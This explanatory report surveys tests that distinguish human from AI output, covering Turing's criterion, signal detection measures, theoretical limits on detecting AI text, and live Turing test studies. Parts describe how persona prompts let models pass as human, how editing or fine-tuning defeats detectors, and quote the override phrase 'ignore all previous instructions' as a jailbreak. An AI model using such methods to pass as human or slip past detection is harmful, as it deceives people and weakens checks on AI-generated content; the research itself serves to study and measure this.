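# Whether tests of telling AI output from human output measure anything durable

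## How a human-versus-AI test works and what its scores mean

In a discrimination test, a judge examines a piece of writing, an image, a recording or a live conversation and must say whether it was produced by a human or by an AI system, called the generator. The judge can be a person or a program, called a detector. Researchers use these tests to track how closely AI output resembles human output. Teachers, editors and online platforms make the same judgment informally. Ordinary people now often do little better than guessing, while the best detectors of AI text have become more accurate. The significance of both findings depends on what goes into the scores and whether the scores would be the same with another generator or judge.

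### Turing's criterion and Turing's forecast

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with something an observer could check. He described a game in which an interrogator puts typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth, though insisting that she is the woman wouldn't help, since the man can type the same thing. He then proposed putting a machine in the man's place.

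Turing asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" with the machine playing as in the game between the man and the woman. The pass mark is therefore the interrogators' error rate with human players, which has to be measured first, and hardly anyone has done that. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) did so in *A Rigorous Turing Test*. In 37 man-woman games, their interrogators identified the players correctly 16 times (43%), which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. When GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old, played the deceiver, interrogators were right in 36 of 37 games. Turing's wording leaves some doubt about whether the machine should pass for a woman or simply for a human being, and Temtsin and colleagues had it play a human.

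Several pages later in his paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers with a storage capacity of about 10<sup>9</sup> would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of a right identification after five minutes of questioning. No such machine existed by 2000, but people began to treat the figures as the pass mark. The organisers of an event for the 60th anniversary of Turing's death relied on them when they announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the test. Temtsin and colleagues consider this use of the figures a misreading. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, also treat the 70% figure as a prediction and not as part of the criterion.

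A machine could fulfil Turing's forecast exactly and still fall well short of his criterion. Interrogators who are right 70% of the time are wrong 30% of the time, whereas interrogators in the man-woman games that Temtsin and colleagues ran were wrong 57% of the time. Turing seems to have thought the full test much harder, since he said in a 1952 radio discussion that a machine would need "at least 100 years" to pass it.

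### One item, two items, or a conversation

Many current studies drop the conversation. The simplest design is a yes/no task in which the judge sees one item, such as an essay, and answers "human" or "AI". In some studies the judge rates how likely the item is to be AI-made, which gives more information per answer. In others the judge may abstain. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), people who had worked online with human and AI teammates could answer "Not sure". The researchers left those answers out when they calculated how well people told the two apart, so the score covers only the cases in which people chose an answer.

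In a forced-choice task, the judge sees two items, knows that one is human and the other AI, and has to say which is which. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Beyond pass or fail*. They collected answers from people and from OpenAI's GPT models to questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding. A judge then read a story followed by one human answer and one AI answer, and had to pick the human's answer on some trials and the AI's on others.

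Turing's three-party game is a live forced choice in which the interrogator chooses the questions and both contestants respond to them. It is usually scored by the AI's win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picks the AI as the human. The yes/no task also has a live version, which Turing sketched in 1952. A jury questions a single contestant, either a computer or a human, and tries to decide which it is.

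### Accuracy, bias and sensitivity

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Chance is the accuracy of someone who guesses, which is 50% when there are two possible answers and half of the items are AI-made. With another mix, 50% is no longer a meaningful baseline. If only one item in ten is AI-made, a judge who always answers "human" is right 90% of the time. A test with only AI items is even worse, because a judge who always answers "AI" gets a perfect score. The psychologist John Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, calls tests with items from only one category a surprisingly common mistake.

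Two separate rates describe a judge better than accuracy does. The hit rate is the share of AI items that the judge correctly calls AI. The false-positive rate is the share of human items that the judge wrongly calls AI. Suppose that three teachers each read 100 essays, 50 by students and 50 by a chatbot:

| Teacher | Chatbot essays called AI | Student essays called AI | Accuracy | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
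|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 60% | 0.51 | 0 |
| Suspicious | 45 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 60% | 0.76 | −0.90 |
| Trusting | 15 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 60% | 0.76 | +0.90 |

All three are right 60 times out of 100. The suspicious teacher accuses 35 honest students, while the trusting teacher accuses five but lets 35 chatbot essays through. They differ in response bias, a judge's tendency to favour one answer regardless of the item.

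The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which separates what an observer can perceive from how readily the observer says yes. In this theory, each item strikes the judge as more or less AI-like. AI items seem more AI-like on average, but impressions of both kinds of item vary, so the bell curves that describe them overlap. The judge sets a cutoff and calls everything above it AI. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. A d′ of zero means the judge cannot tell the sources apart. The bias measure c is the distance of the cutoff from the midpoint between the peaks. When AI is the category to detect, the judge leans towards "AI" if c is negative and towards "human" if it is positive.

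Both follow from the hit rate H and the false-positive rate F. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A rate of exactly 0 or 1 has no finite z, so researchers usually adjust the counts, for instance by adding half a hit and one trial. For the even-handed teacher, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.40) is −0.25, so d′ is 0.51 and c is zero. The suspicious and the trusting teacher are somewhat better at telling the essays apart than the even-handed one. Their bias lowers their scores, and without it each would get about 65% right.

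Two observers can also have the same sensitivity (d′) but different accuracy. Wixted compares an observer with an 84% hit rate and a 16% false-positive rate to one with rates of 98% and 50%. The first is right 84% of the time and the second 74%, but d′ is about 2 for both.

Test design also affects the score, even when the judge stays the same. Stanislaw and Todorov illustrate a d′ of 2 with an observer who leans slightly towards "yes", with a hit rate of 93% and a false-positive rate of 31%. On an even mix of items, that observer is right 81% of the time. Without the lean, the observer would be right 84% of the time. In a forced choice between two items, the score would be 92%, because comparing two items gives the observer more information than judging one alone. In this example, comparing forced-choice and yes/no scores without converting them would suggest an 8- to 11-point difference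 in skill where there is none.

The d′ formula isolates sensitivity only if both bell curves are normal and equally wide, and Stanislaw and Todorov consider the assumption of equal widths especially doubtful. Many studies, especially studies of detectors, therefore report the area under the ROC curve, which plots the hit rate against the false-positive rate for every possible cutoff. The area equals the accuracy the same judge would reach in a forced choice between one AI item and one human item, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

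Forced choice, in which the judge only has to compare answers, removes bias if the judge has no prior preference for one position. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4, when used as a judge, strongly tended to choose whichever answer came first.

Interrogators can also score below chance. Wellyanto and colleagues cite live tests in which interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be the human in 73% of games when the model had a persona prompt, an instruction to behave like a particular kind of person. A 50% result would have shown less ability to tell the two apart, because interrogators who noticed no difference would have split their votes evenly. At 73%, they were responding to some real difference between the model and the human contestants but labeling it wrongly.

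### Why the leaning matters, and when it is sensible

People often lean towards answering "human". *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025) found this bias when participants rated how likely each post was to be AI-made, and it was strongest for social media posts. The bias is not necessarily an error, since a judge who expects few AI items is right to demand more evidence before calling anything AI. *Represented but misread* (2026) used this link between expectation and bias to test whether language models judge texts as the theory describes. The models were told that about 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. If the theory fits, this should shift a model's bias but not its sensitivity.

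A change in bias can also look like learning. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that analysts became more accurate after a course in spotting AI-generated images. But the course had shown them 50 AI images and only seven real ones, so they might just have become more likely to answer "AI". To account for that possibility, the researchers calculated d′ and c before and after the course, which they could not have done without the false-positive rate.

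### What a flag is worth

Someone who uses a judge in real life wants to know how likely the judge is to be right after calling an essay AI-made. That depends on the base rate, the share of all items in the setting that are AI-made.

Suppose a human reader judges 10,000 essays, of which 1,000 are AI-made, with a hit rate of 55% and a false-positive rate of 32%. Both rates are illustrative, though the first is close to the pooled rate of 55.54% that *As good as chance*, a meta-analysis of 56 papers, reports for people detecting deepfakes. The reader flags 550 of the AI essays and 2,880 of the 9,000 human essays, so 16% of the 3,430 flags are right. A flag therefore raises the chance that an essay is AI-made from 10% to 16%. An essay the reader passes as human still has a 7% chance of being AI-made.

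On the same pile, a detector with a 97% hit rate and a 0.01% false-positive rate (again, illustrative figures) would flag 970 AI essays and about one human essay, so nearly every flag would be correct.

In general, with base rate b, the share of flags that are right is

bH / [bH + (1 − b)F]

When b is small, the false-positive rate strongly affects the share of flags that are right, because it applies to the much larger number of human items. Even if the detector's false-positive rate were only 1%, it would wrongly flag 90 essays, about one in twelve of its flags. The base rate matters just as much. If half of the 10,000 essays were AI-made, 63% of the human reader's flags would be right, although the reader would be no more skilled. So a figure such as "16% of flags were right" depends on both the judge and the setting, and it does not carry over to a school where students use AI more or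 less often.

### What would make a score durable

In this report, a result is durable if it still holds when the generator, the judge or the test conditions change. Companies replace their models every few months, but the prompt can matter as much as the model. Temtsin and colleagues instructed GPT-4-Turbo to pose as a student at a New Zealand university, answer in no more than two sentences and make frequent grammatical errors. Another prompt would have produced a different opponent, so their result strictly applies only to that model with that prompt.

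Scores also vary with the judges. Wellyanto and colleagues describe an earlier test in which AI imitations of one person's messages did far better with strangers than with that person's acquaintances. The humans that the AI is compared with matter too. In one live test that Wellyanto and colleagues cite, interrogators judged the real people to be human only 66% of the time, so a machine needed only that rate to match them. Finally, conditions such as the time allowed vary. Many live tests stop after five minutes, while the interrogators who faced GPT-4-Turbo had no limit and took about 14 minutes on average.

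A score at chance is the hardest to interpret because it can have two causes, which Zhao and colleagues call a failure of encoding and a failure of readout. In a failure of encoding, human and AI output overlap so closely that the items hold no usable information about their source, and no judge could do better. In a failure of readout, the information is there but this particular judge does not extract it. In their experiments, GPT-5 as judge told human answers from GPT-5's answers much more reliably than people did, so people's modest scores were at least partly a failure of readout. A different judge can score above chance where the failure was one of readout, but a failure of encoding would keep every judge at chance for as long as the generator and the human writers stayed the same.

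## The theoretical limit on telling two sources apart

Total variation distance, or TV, measures how far apart two sources are on a scale from 0 to 1. The TV between human and AI output limits how accurately any judge, present or future, can tell them apart. In 2023, two groups based largely at the University of Maryland drew opposite conclusions from this limit. One concluded that detection would fail as AI models improved, while the other concluded that it would nearly always remain possible given enough text.

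### Total variation distance and the two caps

Suppose that people and a chatbot answer the question "How was your weekend?" with one of four replies:

| Reply | People | Chatbot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Good, thanks." | 40% | 30% | −10 |
| "Not bad." | 30% | 20% | −10 |
| "Busy!" | 20% | 10% | −10 |
| "It was lovely, thank you for asking." | 10% | 40% | +30 |

TV is half the sum of the absolute differences, which here is 30 percentage points, or 0.3. It ranges from 0, when each reply is equally common in both sources, to 1, when the sources have no reply in common.

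The best strategy for a judge who knew this table would be to name whichever source gives the reply more often, which means calling the long reply AI and the other three human. The hit rate is then 40% and the false-positive rate 10%, so the judge is right 65% of the time on an even mix. Any other choice of which replies to call AI does worse, because the hit rate then exceeds the false-positive rate by less than 30 percentage points.

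The same reasoning applies to essays, although nobody could write out the table. The hit rate H can never exceed the false-positive rate F by more than TV. On an even mix, accuracy equals 1/2 + (H − F)/2, so

accuracy ≤ (1 + TV) / 2

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, states the same result as a lower bound on error, (1 − TV)/2. Detection could be error-free only if the AI could never produce a text that a person might write.

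A second cap applies to the area under the ROC curve, the plot of hit rate against false-positive rate. For any false-positive rate F, the hit rate is at most F + TV, and it can't exceed 1. The curve therefore stays under a line that starts at height TV and rises to 1. The part of the unit square above that line is a triangle with area (1 − TV)²/2, which leaves

area ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

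| TV | Highest accuracy on an even mix | Cap on the area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.595 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.755 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.875 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 0.995 |

A judge who knows both distributions always reaches the accuracy cap. The area cap is looser. In the weekend example it is 0.755, but the best possible judge reaches only 0.67.

### The argument that detection must fail

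Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived the area cap and used it to predict that as language models imitate human writing more closely, TV will shrink and even the best possible detector will approach chance. Detection could become useless well before TV reaches zero. For example, a university that wants to catch 90% of AI essays while accusing no more than 1% of honest students needs a TV of at least 0.89.

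The mathematics is not in dispute, but Sadasivan and colleagues openly assume that TV shrinks as models improve. To test this, they first trained small neural networks on artificial three-token sequences, for which they could calculate TV exactly, and found that larger networks came closer to the source. They then compared web text with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. There are far too many possible texts to estimate their probabilities, so they sorted the model's vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups. TV between these sequences also fell as model size increased. But sorting words into groups can only hide differences, so the true TV was at least as large as the measured one and need not have fallen at the same rate.

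*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) makes a stronger version of the forecast, in which convergence on human text is the goal of training and detection is temporary. The way models are pretrained gives this some support. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of mostly human text. This lowers the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse the model predicts human text than a perfect model would. By Pinsker's inequality, TV is at most the square root of half this divergence.

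However, the divergence adds up over the length of a text. Guaranteeing a TV of at most 0.1 on a 500-token essay by this route requires a total divergence of at most 0.02, or an average of 0.00004 per token. A model could therefore predict each word extremely well and still produce text that can be told apart from human writing over a few pages.

### The reply that more text restores detection

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) based their reply, *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, on this accumulation. Their example is a Twitter account that might be a bot. A single post may reveal almost nothing, but an investigator can collect hundreds. They show that if the posts are independent and the TV between single posts is above zero, however small, the TV between collections rises towards 1 as the collections grow.

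Suppose an ideal, unbiased judge has a d′ of 0.2 on a single text. That judge is right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. Now suppose the judge gets 100 independent texts, all from the same source, and adds up the evidence from each. The total difference between the sources is 100 times as large, but the random variation is only 10 times as large, because chance highs and lows partly cancel out. So d′ rises to 2, and the judge is right 84% of the time. With 25 texts the judge would be right 69% of the time, and with 400 texts, 98%.

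The number of texts needed grows in proportion to 1/TV², so if a new model halves the distance per text, the judge needs four times as many texts to do as well as before. The two papers are compatible, as Schnell also points out, because Sadasivan and colleagues hold the amount of text fixed and let the distance shrink, while Chakraborty and colleagues hold the distance fixed and let the amount of text grow. On this reasoning, detection should fail first for single short texts.

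Chakraborty and colleagues also ran experiments, mostly with generators that are now obsolete. In one, the area under the ROC curve of a simple classifier rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it received two passages from the same source instead of one. In theory, if the evidence is normally distributed, a second independent passage should raise the area only to about 0.81, so something besides the extra evidence probably helped.

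*Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2024) turns the idea into a working procedure. The program reads texts from one unknown source, one at a time, and bets on each that the source is not human. If the source is human, the bets should not make money on average. The program calls the source AI once its winnings reach a preset multiple of the stake. A multiple of 100 keeps the chance of calling a human source AI at 1% or less, no matter how many texts the program reads. Given enough texts, it detects an AI source.

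### When more text does not help

The example assumes that the 100 texts are independent, but Sadasivan and colleagues object that texts rarely are. Sentences in one document resemble each other, a teacher can't ask a student for dozens of essays, and the person behind a bot may write some of its posts.

Even weak dependence between texts by the same author can greatly limit a judge's accuracy. Someone who writes stiffly in one post will probably write stiffly in the next, so a judge who mistakes that person for a machine once is likely to do so again. Suppose the judge's impressions of different texts by the same author have a correlation of just 0.1. Then 100 texts bring the judge in the example to 62% accuracy instead of 84%, and no number of further texts would bring it to 63%. After a while, the judge learns the author's style more precisely from additional posts but remains uncertain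 whether a person could have that style.

Under a second theorem by Chakraborty and colleagues, dependence between texts raises the number needed for detection but never makes detection impossible. The theorem assumes that the texts fall into independent groups, such as topics, and a personal style that runs through everything an author writes breaks that assumption. For the same reason, Schnell cautions that a longer text never makes an ideal judge less accurate but may not reduce the error to zero.

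Editing can also make AI text impossible to tell from human text, however long the text is. Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, calculated the exact threshold when an editor replaces a share of an AI's words. It depends on the word choice that the AI overuses most, compared with the human writer it most resembles. If the AI makes that choice r times as often as the writer, an editor who replaces a share 1 − 1/r of the words can make the text match the writer's exactly. With less editing, detection errors vanish as the text gets longer. The chatbot in the weekend example gives its long reply four times as often as people do, so an editor would have to replace 75% of its replies. With an r of 1.25, replacing 20% would be enough. These figures assume the most skilful editor possible, who knows both distributions perfectly. The proof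 also assumes that each word depends only on a fixed number of preceding words.

Some AI text resembles human text even without editing. *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) models AI documents as mixtures in which some passages follow the same distribution as human writing. If half the sentences do, the distance per sentence between AI and human text is halved, and the judge needs about four times as many sentences for the same accuracy.

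### Many kinds of human, many kinds of AI

A schoolchild, a lawyer and a novelist write differently, so there is no single human distribution of the kind assumed so far, and a judge usually doesn't know which kind of writer produced a text. Garland (2026) works out the consequences for universities in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*. If 10% of students write so much like the AI that the TV between their essays and its essays is only 0.05, a detector that catches 80% of AI essays must also flag at least 75% of the essays those students write themselves. It would then falsely flag at least 7.5% of all honest essays, or at least 750 if 10,000 students each submit one. If the university instead limits every student's risk of a false accusation to 1%, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI essays. These limits don't depend on AI models improving further.

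It is unclear whether such students exist. A TV of 0.05 is very small for a whole essay, because small differences in habit add up over hundreds of words. Garland calls the numbers illustrative and supports them with a 2023 study in which seven detectors flagged an average of 61% of essays by non-native English speakers as AI-written. But bad detectors can produce that result even if the students' writing doesn't overlap with AI output. Schnell cites contrary evidence from Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, an admissions test. These detectors separated human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly and put non-native writers at no disadvantage.

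A more robust result from Garland's mathematics is that the TV between the AI and a whole class's pooled writing can't exceed the average of the TVs between the AI and each student. It can be much smaller, because a varied class can together cover the AI's range even if no single student writes like it. A teacher who knows a student's earlier work therefore has an easier task than a detector that sees one anonymous essay. That would help explain why AI imitations of one person's messages did better with strangers than with acquaintances in the test Wellyanto and colleagues describe.

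AI output also varies with the model, its settings and the prompt, so each total variation distance applies only to one human population and one AI system used in a particular way.

### Commercial models do not aim to pass as human

The forecast of shrinking TV assumes that the goal of training is imitation, but for commercial models imitation is only the first stage. After pretraining, developers train the "base model" further to follow instructions and to give answers that people rate highly. Several studies suggest that this post-training moves a model away from human writing. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) had base models and their post-trained versions continue the same human-written openings, and detectors flagged the post-trained versions more often. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) also found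 that a base model came closest to human style overall.

In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) counted 67 linguistic features in human texts and in texts from seven post-trained open models, across five types of language ranging from news reports to spoken conversation. The models' texts differed from the human texts more than two samples of human texts differed from each other. Which model came closest to the human texts depended on the type of language, and larger models were not consistently closer.

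A model can be detectable even if each of its texts looks human. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) reports that models cover less of the range of human responses than equally large samples of people do, and that their output clusters near the centre of that range. As an extreme case, suppose a model writes only the more typical half of what people write and matches them exactly within that half. The TV is 0.5, yet a person could have written any one of the model's texts. Given one text, the best judge is right 75% of the time, but only by calling every typical text AI, which misclassifies half of all human texts. Ten texts from the same source give much stronger evidence, because someone who drew each text independently from the full human range would produce ten typical ones in a row only about once in 1,000 times.

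A determined user can still try to make AI output indistinguishable from human writing. *When Detection Fails* (2025) reports that after models were trained further on real social media posts, both people and specially trained detectors became much worse at recognising their output. The mechanism that Sadasivan and colleagues describe works when someone uses it deliberately, but ordinary commercial development has not consistently made AI output harder to detect.

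### Whether the cap binds

The cap matters in practice only where judges come close to it, and nobody knows the TV for full-length text from current models. Test scores can only set a lower bound on it. As Garland notes, a judge with accuracy a on an even mix proves that TV is at least 2a − 1. In *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025), a detector was right on 97.33% of texts in a small test with a base model, which implies a TV of about 0.95 or more, apart from sampling error. It made no errors on some post-trained versions. The high accuracy of the best detectors in 2026 likewise implies large distances on the texts that researchers gave them. A judge who is right 54% of the time proves only that TV is at least 0.08. TV could still be 0.9 if the judge missed nearly all of the evidence.

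TV also includes differences that no practical judge could use. Language models choose their words with a pseudorandom number generator, a program whose output looks random but follows entirely from a starting number, the seed. Critics of the cap pointed out that this makes AI output extremely predictable in principle, so its TV from human text is almost 1. Sadasivan and colleagues replied with a version of TV that counts only differences an efficient program could find. Pseudorandomness adds almost nothing to this version when the program doesn't have the seed. Watermarks deliberately create a similar kind of difference, which only someone with the key can detect.

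An interrogator in a live test can influence how much the two sources' outputs differ, while a judge who receives a finished text cannot. Schnell treats each questioning strategy as producing one distribution of transcripts for human contestants and another for the AI. The best interrogator picks the strategy that makes the two distributions differ most. The freedom to choose each question based on the previous answers can never make the best strategy worse, and it can make it far better. How much people gain from this freedom depends on whether they know what to ask.

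## Live conversation: Turing tests with people as judges

Interrogators in a live Turing test can ask anything, and most of them make small talk. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) counted small talk in 61% of games and questions about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 played an introverted young person in those games, interrogators took it for the human 73% of the time. The same model lost most of its games without that role, and other researchers have had quite different results with similar tests.

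### Jones and Bergen's three-party test

The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a platform for paid study participants. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human contestant. The interrogator had two side-by-side chats, one with a person and one with an AI system, and exchanged messages of up to 300 characters with both. After at most five minutes, the interrogator picked the contestant who seemed human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. A typical game lasted 4.2 minutes and eight messages. Participants got no feedback between rounds, so interrogators had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

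Four systems played the AI contestant: GPT-4.5, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's older GPT-4o, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. In every prompt, the researchers told the language model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. They also supplied the rules of the game, recent news and facts that the human contestants would know, such as the psychology courses on offer. In some games, they also gave GPT-4.5 and Llama a persona prompt, which told them to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They chose this persona after testing five prompts and seven models. The software delayed the AI's messages according to their length, so that speed would not give it away.

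| AI contestant | Win rate, undergraduates | Win rate, Prolific | Win rate, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen decided in advance that a model would pass if its win rate was not significantly below 50%. Under this rule, a model would also pass if its interrogators weren't paying attention, and the study included ELIZA to check for this. Interrogators rejected ELIZA in 77% of games, so they could spot a weak opponent, though this doesn't prove they would have noticed subtler flaws.

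GPT-4.5 did significantly better than 50% with both groups of judges when it used the persona, but did not do significantly better than ELIZA with either group when it didn't. The results also depended on the judges, since without the persona both GPT-4.5 and Llama passed with Prolific participants and failed with undergraduates.

### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 new Prolific participants, who had to keep talking for the full 15 minutes. They used GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had retired. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and Llama won 56%, while ELIZA won 17%. Again, both language models passed, although GPT-5's lead over the human contestants was only marginally significant.

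Jones and Bergen conclude that haste did not cause the earlier result. The extra time may still have helped interrogators a little. In the five-minute games against Prolific participants, Llama with the same persona had won 65% and ELIZA had won 27%. Either drop could be chance, but both win rates fell when interrogators had more time. GPT-5's 59% is harder to compare with GPT-4.5's 76% because both the model and the time limit changed.

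A much longer test might be harder for the AI. Jones and Bergen suggest conversations of an hour or more, and a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor calls for two-hour interviews.

### What interrogators asked and which clues they trusted

In half of the five-minute games, interrogators asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences. In 19% they asked whether the contestant was human. They were most often right when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak", a message like "ignore all previous instructions" that is meant to make a model abandon its prompt. Few interrogators did either, and those who did may have been right more often because they were better interrogators. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen point out that models are trained on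 a great deal of text about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face.

Interrogators most often explained their verdicts by citing the contestant's writing style (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%). Many had only a gut feeling. Verdicts were most accurate when interrogators cited how the contestant handled questions or its ignorance of something an AI would know. To pass, a model therefore has to keep much of its knowledge out of its answers.

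Undergraduates identified the human more often than Prolific participants did, and this was true for all but one of the questioning strategies. They may have benefited from talking to fellow students, whom they could ask about campus slang or lunch spots. Still, most of them picked GPT-4.5 with the persona over the other student. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots reliably made interrogators more accurate. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) gives 557 pairs of the transcripts to language models to test whether a better judge could have identified the human more often from the same conversations.

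### A clue that backfired in Finnish

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected Finns to be harder to fool because language models learn from far less Finnish than English text and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written standard. In an earlier imitation game between people, even second-generation Finnish Somalis had trouble passing as majority Finns.

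Thirty-six people completed the Finnish test in May 2026, each acting as an interrogator while also answering another interrogator's questions as the human contestant. The interrogator typed a question, read one answer from a person and one from OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2, then chose the answer they thought was human and explained why. They repeated this for at least three questions before giving a final verdict. There was no time limit, and games lasted 30 to 100 minutes.

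Of the final verdicts, 17 (47%) were right and 16 were wrong. Segersven and Henttonen counted the other three as undecided because the interrogators had given those choices the lowest confidence rating. The model passed, contrary to the preregistered prediction.

The interrogators' reasons suggest why. In 23 of the 178 rounds of questioning, interrogators cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times, because the AI had usually written the more colloquial answer. One interrogator asked what advice the contestants would give their ten-year-old selves. One contestant, in colloquial Finnish with a comma missing, advised not worrying so much about what others think. The other suggested exercising earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The interrogator judged the colloquial answer to be the human one, citing its style. In earlier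 imitation games in which people imitated other people, language had been the most reliable clue.

Interrogators were right more often than wrong when they relied instead on personal memories and tastes, or on what they knew about the weaknesses of language models. So they seem to have scored near chance on average because they misread the AI's style, which cancelled out what they gained from other clues. The evidence for this is not strong, though, because the two researchers who sorted the rounds by type of clue at first disagreed about 39% of them.

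Giving the model the length of the human's answer and telling it to match also removed one possible clue. Segersven and Henttonen acknowledge that this may have helped the model.

### Why a closer copy of Turing's game gave the opposite result

In an experiment by Temtsin and colleagues, interrogators correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo as the AI in 36 of 37 games, which seems incompatible with a 73% win rate. Temtsin and colleagues blame the five-minute limit in other tests, which they think discourages interrogators from probing further. Their own interrogators could take as long as they liked, and only four of the 74 games ended within five minutes. If a limit is unavoidable, the researchers recommend at least 14 minutes.

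Game length probably explains little of the gap. Judges in Temtsin and colleagues' study were no more accurate in longer games, and Jones and Bergen's models still passed after 15 minutes. The participants also differed. Temtsin and colleagues tested people in person at a single New Zealand university and excluded computer science and philosophy students from the games against the AI. But Jones and Bergen's undergraduates also shared a campus, and GPT-4.5 with its persona still passed with them as judges.

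The model and the prompt are more likely causes. GPT-4-Turbo was older, and according to Jones and Bergen, interrogators in other three-party tests also caught older language models more than 90% of the time. Temtsin and colleagues also told the model to write in formal language while making frequent grammatical errors, an odd combination for a student in a casual chat. They told it to wait before answering, but a language model cannot delay its own output, so quick replies could have exposed it if the software didn't add a delay. The two experiments used different models and different prompts, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to each.

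### Group discussions and personal friends

In *The Collective Turing Test*, judges read discussions but cannot ask questions. Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed 203 people real Reddit discussions, each beside a simulated one of the same length and structure. Participants picked the real one 61% of the time. They did better against GPT-4o (66%) than against Llama 3 70B (56%), though the researchers gave neither model a persona and told both only to behave like Reddit users. Bouleimen and colleagues argue that the 39% error rate exceeds the traditional 30% threshold for passing. But guessing between two discussions gives an error rate of 50%, so the participants had some skill. The most successful participants often mentioned tone, particularly a lack of sarcasm, irony or humour in the AI's comments.

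Longer discussions did not significantly improve accuracy overall. Accuracy was highest for discussions of eight comments and fell towards chance at 16, perhaps because readers lost focus.

In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models talked live in mixed groups, and every member was both a judge and a respondent. Participants still sometimes mistook models for people.

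Wellyanto and colleagues propose a harder test, in which the AI must pass as a particular person. In their Personal Imitation Game, the interrogator chats for up to ten minutes with two players who both claim to be someone the interrogator knows, though only one of them is. The game is difficult even when everyone is human. In ten groups of three friends, interrogators identified the real person in 17 of 30 rounds (57%). The rules added to the difficulty, since players had to discuss a set topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and interrogators could not use personal questions to identify their friend.

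The researchers then had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro imitate their lead author, giving it his personality test results, a short autobiography and excerpts from an archive of 434,085 chat messages. Twenty of his friends played, without knowing that an AI would take part. When the AI competed against a friend who was also imitating the author, interrogators took the AI for him in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed against the author himself, they picked the author in 13 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance. For the second, the 95% confidence interval runs from 43% to 82%, so the interrogators may have been guessing or may have been very good at telling the two apart.

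When the researchers asked afterwards, only six of the 20 friends said they had suspected an AI. Others had noticed something off about the imitation but had not concluded that it came from an AI. The AI overdid the author's habits, repeating "Yo bruh" and the same emojis, and it did not object when a friend called it incompetent. One friend recognised the real author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. The AI could read the same exchange but ignored it.

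### What counts as passing

A pass usually means that researchers found no significant difference between the interrogators' verdicts and guessing, which is more likely with a small sample. In the Finnish test, the model would still have passed if interrogators had been right in 23 of 36 verdicts (64%), because that result is statistically compatible with guessing. The 36 games therefore rule out very skilled interrogators but not moderately skilled ones.

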